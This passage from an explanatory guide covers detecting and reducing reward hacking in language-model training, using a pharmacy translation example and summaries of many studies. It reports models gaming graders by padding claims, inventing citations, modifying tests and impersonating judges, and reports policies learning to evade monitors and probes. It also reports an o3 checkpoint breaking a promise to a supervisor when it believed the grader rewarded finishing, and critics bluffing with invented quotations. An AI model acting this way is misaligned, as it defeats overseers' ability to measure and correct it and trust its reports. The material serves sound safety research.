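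*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a policy whose reward depended on how many of its claims a checker could support. When the reward covered only factual precision, precision improved, but an LLM judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not, partly because some of the new facts were irrelevant. Adding a score for relevance raised the trained model's win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. With a large reward for detail as well, the policy made 88% more factual claims than the original model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%.

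The reward formula itself slightly favours padding. Its main term divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 gets 9/11, or 0.82, and one with 90 out of 100 gets 90/101, or 0.89, although both are 90% accurate.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with this method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. That result can't be attributed to the reward, because their run was a tenth of the original length and the reward never rose. Irrelevant claims were also common with other training methods. Excluding these claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

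The closest study on citations, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), put 900 questions to 12 open models at different stages of training. When the prompt asked for citations, the share of answers with at least one invented reference rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. It fell from 9% to 1% in models that had only been pretrained, which rarely cited anything. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, 45% of answers contained invented references, so length explains only part of the increase.

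Naboulsi also built a simple judge that compared answers by the number and appearance of their citations, without checking whether the citations existed. It preferred the fully trained model's answer to the pretrained model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the result was nearly always a tie, so the judge was rewarding quantity.

A grader like that would encourage invented references, but Naboulsi didn't train a model with one. Most of the rise in fabrication had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers without any reward. Instruction-following could also explain the rise, since a model told to cite sources may invent them if it can't produce real ones.

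Reward schemes for research agents still leave room for reward hacking. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains such agents, includes two prompts for judging citations. One gives no credit to a factual claim that needs a citation and lacks one. The other counts a source as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the claim. A policy trained on these two scores could do well by attaching a loosely related source to every sentence. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) scores relevance and factual support separately, which would prevent this if the judge can tell the two apart.

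To test whether a research agent pads its reports because the grader doesn't check sources, researchers could train two copies of the agent on the same prompts. One copy's grader would read only the report, and the other's would also open the sources. If citations, headings and claims multiplied only under the first grader, and the share of claims that the sources support fell, the lack of source checking would clearly be the cause.

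### Choosing what to check

Checking every claim is the most thorough option and the most expensive. Kim and colleagues paid about $1.65 per claim. At that rate, checking the pharmacy's review would cost $165, and checking a GRPO group of eight reviews would cost about $1,320.

Automatic checkers are much cheaper, but they also make mistakes. Naboulsi's database lookups were right for only 46% of a hand-checked sample of citations. Adding a language model that could search the web raised this to 96%, but accuracy was only 72% on a second sample with more invented references. The model's most common mistake was labeling a real citation as fake. It also failed to reach medical sources more often than others, partly because of paywalls. A policy trained against such a checker might learn to avoid citing medical journals, as Yue and Vance's policies learned to avoid the capitals of former states.

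| Method | Checks for a review with 100 claims | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 100 | Missing topics, irrelevant facts, conclusions that don't follow |
| Random tenth | 10 | Any particular false claim, 90% of the time |
| Stage by stage | One per section, then one per layer of summaries | Mistakes from earlier stages, and themes spread thinly across sections |

Grading in stages works well when a document's sections can be understood on their own. Keeping the intermediate summaries makes mistakes easier to find. *VeriTrail* (2025) traces claims in the final summary back through these to the original text, so a reader can see where an error was introduced.

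The pharmacy's owner could combine these methods within the hour by checking five claims that the review's main recommendations depend on and five picked at random after the model has finished writing. The owner could use the remaining ten minutes to list what a review of dispensing errors should cover and see what is missing, because checking individual claims would not reveal omissions.

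## Detecting the problem during and after training

A developer can check a policy during training by testing a random sample of its outputs. The test results never affect the reward.

### A hidden audit

Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular points in training. At each checkpoint, the pharmacy takes a random sample of new translations. The assistant grades them under the usual conditions, and the fluent pharmacists mark each one right or wrong. The pharmacists' verdicts must stay out of the reward, or the policy will train on them too and the pharmacy will lose its independent measure. Repeatedly adjusting the training until the pharmacists' results look good also destroys that independence, but more slowly. The sample should come from ordinary prompts, because a policy that recognises an audit may behave differently.

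Suppose the pharmacists mark 400 labels at each of two checkpoints and find 160 wrong each time. The assistant accepted 48 of the earlier wrong labels (30%) and 80 of the later ones (50%). The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 160 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 160) ≈ 0.054

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 20-point rise, so it runs from roughly 9 to 31 points. The assistant is very probably accepting more wrong labels, but the size of the change is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many labels.

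This formula treats the 160 errors as independent, which they aren't if the sample includes several translations of the same label. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, and 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage. With the smaller factor, the pharmacy's interval would widen to span about 0 to 40 points.

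Using the same labels at both checkpoints narrows the margin of error. A label that is difficult at one checkpoint is usually difficult at the other, so Miller recommends comparing results question by question to remove this shared variation. If all 160 errors were on the same labels both times and the assistant's verdicts had a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, the margin would shrink from 10.5 points to about 7.4.

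The pharmacy can test the audit by drawing two samples from the same checkpoint, where there is no true difference. If the audit often reports a change between them, its margins of error are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this null test and cites an estimate that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

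Frequent audits also produce false alarms by chance. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Lyu and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring a rise in two successive checks. They measured the rise from the start of training, so that errors the judge had always accepted didn't count as hacking.

### Two curves from one training run

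*SeekJudge* (2026) shows what an audit can add to the training score. It trained agents to operate desktop programs and used a reward model to judge every attempt. Fixed rules also checked each attempt, but only the reward model's verdict affected training. The table shows the changes over 75 steps, averaged over three applications.

| Reward model | Rise in attempts it accepted | Rise in attempts the rules accepted | Rise the rules didn't confirm |
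|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |

A developer who looked only at the training scores would have preferred the run with CUAJudge, which improved the agent less. With a third reward model, OS-Themis, the unconfirmed rise was 2.9 points.

When no such rules exist, a stronger judge can supply the second curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same outputs every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores is the warning sign. A judge that always scores a fixed amount too high would shift its curve but wouldn't make the two curves diverge.

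The approval-accuracy gap is harder to interpret for graders that accept or reject outputs, because it also depends on how many outputs are correct. If a grader always accepted 95% of correct outputs, the gap would stay at 9 points even if accuracy rose from 60% to 80% while the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong outputs it accepts, rose from 30% to 65%. The audit should therefore report the FPR as well as the gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead tracks the judge's agreement with the correct answers, using a measure that counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and treats a fall in agreement as reward hacking.

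### Why each checkpoint needs its own labels

Marking 400 labels at every checkpoint is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the assistant's error rates once and use them to correct later acceptance rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction:

accuracy = (acceptance − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This correction fails when training changes the error rates. In the earlier example of a doubled FPR, acceptance rose to 81% while accuracy stayed at 60%. Correcting with the old error rates, a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30, would give an estimated accuracy of (0.81 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 78%. Reward hacking would then look like an 18-point improvement in accuracy.

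*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a comparison of two finished models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this value, which magnifies any mistake when the value is small.

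A safer way to save labels is to let the pharmacists mark a few hundred outputs from the current checkpoint, then use the assistant's verdicts on a larger set to refine the estimate:

accuracy = share right in the marked sample + λ × (acceptance in the large set − acceptance in the marked sample)

The weight λ falls towards zero when the assistant's verdicts carry little information about correctness, which leaves only the pharmacists' figure. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a method of this kind correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, which was too high. Very poor judges therefore remain a problem even with the right method.

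### When a rising false-positive rate is a false alarm

A policy can get better while the assistant accepts a larger share of its errors. Suppose 40 labels in 100 are wrong at first, 20 with obvious errors and 20 with subtle ones. The assistant accepts 2 of the obviously wrong labels and 10 of the subtly wrong ones, so the FPR is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If training removes all the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, the FPR becomes 10 out of 20, or 50%. The audit would show the same 20-point rise as before, but patients would get 10 accepted wrong labels in every 100 instead of 12.

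In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers to measure how large this effect can be without any training against the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, the result that *Checking the Checkers* cites. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution.

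Comparing errors on the same questions, as Wen and colleagues did, prevents a shift towards harder questions from raising the FPR, but a better model can still make a subtler mistake on the same question. Zhou and colleagues had already limited their comparison to problems that every model got wrong at least once, and the difference was still 51 points. The match was much closer in the QuALITY experiment, where both policies had chosen the same wrong option. The pharmacy could get nearer to that by also comparing errors of the same type, such as swapped doses with swapped doses.

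A control run is a more convincing test. The pharmacy trains a second copy of the starting policy with gold labels as the reward and audits it the same way. If the assistant accepts 50% of wrong labels from the first policy and 35% from the control, the control leaves 15 points of the rise unexplained. With 160 wrong labels from each policy, the interval for that difference is about 4 to 26 points. The interval covers only sampling error, and two runs with identical settings can end differently, so the pharmacy should repeat both runs if it can.

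A control run trained on gold labels will probably improve faster, so the comparison should use checkpoints with similar accuracy, even if they come from different training steps. Gold labels for a full run may cost too much, but a short run on a few hundred labels is still informative. A control run doesn't show whether training created the errors or only made existing ones more common. Zhang answered this for code by sampling the untrained models again and looking for the same mistakes.

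### Regrading the same outputs with more understanding

Another test is to have people with different levels of understanding grade the same outputs. The pharmacy mixes labels from before and after training, hides which are which, and gives them to groups of graders with different amounts of time and help. Each group should consist of different people, since someone who has already studied a label will remember it. The figures below are invented, and the last two columns continue the examples of a doubled FPR and a policy that stopped making obvious errors.

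| Grader | Accepted before training | Accepted after reward hacking | Accepted after real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with three minutes | 69% | 81% | 86% |
| Assistant with thirty minutes and a dictionary | 64% | 70% | 83% |
| Fluent pharmacist | 60% | 60% | 80% |

After reward hacking, the gain shrinks from 12 points to 6 and then to zero as the graders understand more, whereas after real improvement it grows slightly, from 17 points to 20. This test is less vulnerable to the harder-errors problem than a comparison of FPRs, because it counts all outputs, not only the wrong ones.

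The level at which the gain disappears also suggests what the assistant was missing. If the gain disappears once the assistant has a dictionary, the policy was benefiting from words the assistant didn't know. If it remains with the dictionary but disappears at the pharmacist level, grammar is a more likely cause. If the gain is negative at the highest level, training made the labels worse.

Graders can understand more of an output if they have extra time, the source text, a translation into a language they read well, or tools such as a program runner. Extra time seems to help. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with sufficient time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of material better than people in a hurry. Help from a language model is less dependable. Among people with sufficient time, those who could use one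 throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one, so giving graders a language model may reduce their understanding.

Using a larger LLM judge as the higher level is also risky. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over a seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger, because both judges missed more errors. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% as judges became more capable. Two judges that show equal gains may share a weakness, so the levels should differ in what the grader can see or check as well as in its ability.

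### Editing the surface and the content separately

Paired edits can show which property raised the policy's acceptance rate. The pharmacy used them before training to look for weaknesses in the assistant, and after training it applies them to the policy's own labels. Suppose acceptance rose from 69% to 81%, and many of the new labels end with a reassuring sentence. The pharmacy deletes that sentence, leaves the instructions unchanged, and gives the labels to assistants who haven't seen them. If acceptance falls to 71%, the sentence accounts for 10 of the 12 points.

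For a reward model that gives numerical scores, *DynaCF* (2026) measures how an edit changes the margin between two answers:

margin = score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer

One test makes the preferred answer's formatting, length or tone more neutral, keeps its content, and scores it again. If the preferred answer originally scored 2.0 and the other answer 1.2, the margin was 0.8. If the neutral version scores 1.0, the margin becomes −0.2 and the preference flips, so the original preference depended on those surface features.

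The opposite edit damages one piece of content but leaves the surface of the text mostly unchanged, for example by replacing "swallow" with "chew". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to make such edits, each aimed at a single attribute. The two kinds of edit are most useful together.

| | Damaging the content lowers acceptance | Damaging the content makes no difference |
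|---|---|---|
| **A plainer surface lowers acceptance** | The grader responds to both, so the gain could come from either | The grader is rewarding the surface |
| **A plainer surface makes no difference** | The grader reads this content, so any errors it still accepts are plausible ones | The grader is responding to something that neither edit changed |

The content result applies only to the property that the edit damaged, and an edit can also change more than intended. A language model asked to remove a friendly tone might also correct the grammar, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes its own rewrites as only approximate. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes earlier work that corrects for this by having the model remove the feature, then put it back, and comparing the two rewritten versions. Because the model rewrote both, its unintended changes largely cancel out. For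 Tigrinya labels, it is simpler to delete whole sentences where possible and have a pharmacist confirm that the instructions haven't changed.

### Gradient fingerprints

Audits and edits test a policy through its outputs. Some researchers instead look for signs of reward hacking inside the model, which could help when the outputs look sound. The probe that failed on Wen and colleagues' model was one such attempt.

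*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called GRIFT. For each output, GRIFT calculates a gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would move to make that output more likely. A full gradient has billions of numbers, so GRIFT adds a small set of parameters to five layers, calculates the gradient for those alone, and compresses the result into a short "fingerprint". It then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A person reads the 16 outputs nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacking. GRIFT scores the remaining outputs by their distance to the two centres.

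The researchers tested GRIFT on mathematics and programming prompts that contained disguised hints. In the mathematics task, the right answer appeared as a problem ID. To find out which responses relied on the hint, they replaced that ID with a wrong answer and checked whether the response was still correct. They also used multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can choose the right option with faulty reasoning.

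On the programming and logic tasks, GRIFT's F1 score was about 80 out of 100. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the answer, scored about 60. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 10 on programming and 40 on logic. In mathematics, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, when the other two methods scored at most 53 and 43. GRIFT's score dropped once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size.

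GRIFT can also filter training data. The researchers stopped RL before hacking became dominant, sampled responses that had passed the grader, removed those GRIFT flagged as suspicious and fine-tuned on the rest. On mathematics, true accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose responses at random. A model trained without hints reached 48.4%, and one that continued RL with hints fell to 5.7%.

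These results cover hints and guesses, which the model processes differently from honest work. If a policy has learned a wrong Tigrinya verb as correct, it may process that verb just as it processes a correct one, and the fingerprint would then miss the error. Someone also has to recognise the hacking in the 32 examples. Strong language models did this in the experiments, but the pharmacy would need a fluent reader. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

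### Monitors that affect the reward

If a developer uses a monitor to penalise reward hacking during training, the monitor becomes part of the grader, and the policy can learn to satisfy it too. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied when this happens in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with known loopholes. In programming, the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. In medical chat, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In biography writing, it could earn more reward for including many facts than it lost for false ones. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

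Two kinds of monitor were tested on the programming task, a probe that read the model's activations and an LLM judge that read its code. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The policies learned to produce hacks that the monitors missed, and in the runs with probes, the policies' activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

The monitors' accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they worked. The researchers built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate, because a policy can't learn to exploit random mistakes. The LLM judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for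 those trained with Qwen3-235B.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also made the policy evade detection more. When penalties were weak or rare, the policy hacked despite occasionally losing reward. Dropping flagged outputs from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations, but hacks that the probe missed still spread. Without a monitor, hacking took over in 60% of runs on an easy problem set and in every run on a hard one, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that only hard problems led to exploitation.

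Wong and colleagues used these lessons to redesign the monitors for the other two tasks. With a stronger judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems, the rate of false agreement with patients fell by 23.2 points compared with unmonitored training. For biographies, the redesigned judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the redesigned probe reduced it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during RL.

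All this evidence comes from one small model, with loopholes that the researchers knew about and could label. A real policy's hacks may be more varied and harder to define. The safest course for detection is to keep at least one monitor out of the reward, for the same reason that the pharmacists' verdicts are kept out of it.

### Testing whether behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader

A policy can exploit a grader without knowing that the grader exists. Swapped doses, for example, become more common during training simply because they score well. But some models seem to take their graders into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers came mainly from OpenAI and Apollo Research,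 an AI safety organisation.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour. If the grader and the user both want a correct translation, a model trying to please either will produce one. Telling the model in its prompt that the grader has unusual preferences doesn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise that it is being tested. Researchers have instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. The documents described what the grader liked but never showed a model acting on that information.

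They trained two copies with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is:

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The second authority is necessary because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it. Early experiments without this contrast failed for that reason.

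To test the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then checked whether the method could identify which was which. It mostly could, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because its training had been the weakest.

They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as RL went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The clearest result came from a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish.

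| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promises in one condition and broke them in the other, so its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The result was similar in a test where it could falsify reports.

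The method also picked out models that had learned to reward hack. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they cheated by modifying the tests. On a harmless choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose less, from 2 points to 15.

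The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the documents didn't instill the intended belief. Fine-tuning might change more than that belief, and future models might notice that someone had planted it.

For the pharmacy, a low score wouldn't rule out reward hacking, because a model with no beliefs about the assistant can still learn to write wrong verbs that pass. A high score would be a reason to distrust good results on tests the model could recognise. The pharmacy could run a version of this experiment with two copies of its model and two sets of documents. In one set, the grader prefers doses in words and patients prefer numerals, and in the other the preferences are reversed.

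### When no gold label exists

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an output is right, as when the pharmacy has no fluent pharmacist or a research report makes a forecast for 2040. The developer can then look for partial substitutes for checking the output directly.

The correct label for a planted error is already known. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends adding planted errors to verified cases when natural errors are too rare to test reviewers with. It measures a reviewer's ability by a sensitivity index, *d′*, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of clean cases accepted, so a reviewer can't score well just by rejecting more. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and accepts 95% of clean cases has a *d′* of about 2.2. If the share of errors caught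 fell to 50%, *d′* would be about 1.6, a drop too small to establish with samples of that size.

If the planted errors stay the same throughout training, they also show whether the assistant has changed. When the assistant accepts more of the policy's labels but no more of the planted errors, the policy's labels have probably changed rather than the assistant's leniency. The planted errors can't show whether those labels got better or just more convincing.

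*A judge not used in training* can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43% in three runs, and that of three judges the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. If the outside judge's scores diverge from the training judge's, the developer has good reason to investigate. If both scores rise together, the policy may have improved or may be fooling both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate has the same limit because it depends on a panel of outside judges. Their self-internalization gap needs no judge but can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

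*Partial checks* test the parts of an output that someone can verify. Back-translation can test whether a dose was translated correctly even if nobody can assess the grammar, and a reader can check the sources behind a forecast long before the outcome is known. The policy may still get worse in every respect these checks don't cover.

*A rehearsal* repeats the experiment on a task that has gold labels. The pharmacy could train the same model to translate its labels into Italian, have an assistant who has taken a year of Italian classes grade the translations, and have fluent Italian speakers audit them. If reward hacking appears in Italian, it is a serious risk in Tigrinya. If it doesn't, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model knows Italian better and makes fewer errors for the assistant to accept.

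If none of these is possible, the developer should claim less. Fiedler gives the same advice for judges that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The pharmacy could truthfully report that its assistants accept 81% of the labels, but not that 81% are correct.

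## Helping the grader understand more

If an audit shows that the pharmacy's assistant accepts too many wrong labels, the pharmacy can improve the grader or change how training uses its scores. Commit-first grading, stronger rubric verifiers and word alignment caught errors that other graders missed. Panels of judges helped less because their members had the same weaknesses.

A repair improves the grader's understanding if it lets the grader judge a property it used to miss. For example, an assistant grading Tigrinya text stops accepting "chew" in place of "swallow" once it has a dictionary entry for the verb. Other repairs only block a particular trick. Banning reassuring sentences does not help the assistant read Tigrinya, so the policy may find another trick.

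### Critics that point out flaws

People often can't find a bug in a program but can confirm it once someone points to the line. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used this idea to build CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. It reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and comments on possible problems.

To get training examples with known bugs, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT was trained on those rankings with RLHF.

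CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques people wrote alone.

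False alarms make a grader reject good work. Suppose the assistant accepts 95% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, and a critic flags 10% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. If the flags are unrelated to the assistant's own mistakes and the assistant rejects every flagged label, the FPR falls from 30% to 12%, but the assistant also rejects 14.5% of correct labels, up from 5%. If it can use a dictionary to dismiss half the false alarms, it rejects only about 10% of correct labels.

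OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group. Even so, a critic that picks out doubtful answers can save reviewers a lot of time.

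McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic's consistent mistakes could add new biases to verdicts made with its help, though they did not train a policy on such verdicts. The risk is greatest when the grader can't check the critic's comments. The pharmacy assistant can look up a verb but would have to trust a comment about Tigrinya grammar, so the critic would in effect be grading the grammar.

### When a critique helps a weak judge

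*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether critiques also help LLM judges. A strong model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was right. In "consultancy", the strong model defended its own answer. In "debate", a second copy of that model critiqued the answer and could agree or disagree with it. The experiment involved no training.

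Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. Judges scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three of five model pairings, with no detectable difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while its false-negative rate stayed about the same.

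Critiques helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the researchers reviewed a set of the judge's correct verdicts. The judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the comments instead of testing them. The same two pairings lacked both a better critic and a judge that checked its claims, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

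The size of the benefit also depended on the judge and its instructions. The next table shows macro-F1 for programming answers by a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35 billion parameters | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122 billion parameters | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
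| 122 billion parameters | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The gain from debate shrank because judges working without a critic improved, while debate scores hardly changed. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the answer's defence and work through an example itself. Removing those instructions helped the smaller judge, apparently because they had led it to reject correct answers. A developer should therefore try a better judge or simpler instructions before adding a critic.

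A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further replies from either side rarely changed the verdict. Adding a second consultant, who defended a separate answer, did not reliably help. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June 2026, Elasky and colleagues add a mathematics task and conclude that the judge must be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

### Debate as a training reward

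A policy in training may learn to get errors past a critic as well as a judge, so one option is to train the critic too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained both the policy and the critic on hard mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights.

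With one speaker, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour. With two speakers, the same policy also learned to write critiques, which the judge read before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

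| Training reward | Best accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's ability to tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, one speaker | 72.6% | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Judge, two speakers | 74.7% | Held up | Stayed stable for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off | No judge |

The two-point improvement closed about 45% of the gap between the one-speaker run and training on correct answers. This result comes from three one-speaker runs and four two-speaker runs, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate was more valuable for keeping accuracy high. Without gold labels, a developer can't tell when a one-speaker run has peaked, and if training continues too long, the policy loses much of what it learned.

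The one-speaker policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of solutions. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Policies trained with debate didn't learn to insert such comments, though they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

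The critic learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a number had to be real or complex. By late in training, it rarely said a solution was correct, even when prompted to confirm correct ones. In early experiments, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors.

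The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The one-speaker policy then exploited it faster. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and a reply from the solver slowed it further. With both, accuracy was nearly as high as with the standard judge and a critique alone. But the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution, and the solver's replies used capital letters and accusations.

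With the standard judge, the reply did not help, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' result. A reply may be worth adding only when the judge is too weak to catch a bluffing critic.

Debate takes more training than a single speaker does. Half of each batch went to critiques, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Changes that needed less training failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking, and requiring numbered steps lowered accuracy. Using critics with fixed weights worked no better than using no critic.

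Debate helps the judge understand more when a critique reveals a real mistake, but the critic's reward depends on persuading the judge. The researchers used correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions well. They also cite a similar experiment in which accuracy rose while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious critiques. A judge can settle some mathematical disputes by calculation, but the assistant would have no comparable check if two models disagreed about Tigrinya grammar.

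### Making outputs easier to check

Training can also reward the policy for outputs that a weak grader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school arithmetic problems, using three roles:

- The verifier, a small model, estimates whether a solution is correct.
- The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
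- The sneaky prover tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

One large model plays both provers, depending on its prompt. Each round first trains a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, then trains the large model against that verifier. The round's sneaky solutions go into the next verifier's training data. Over several rounds, the verifier learns to catch errors that fooled earlier versions.

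Kirchner and colleagues then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. When it was trained as the helpful prover, they judged its final solutions about as well as the starting model's, and it solved more problems than the starting model.

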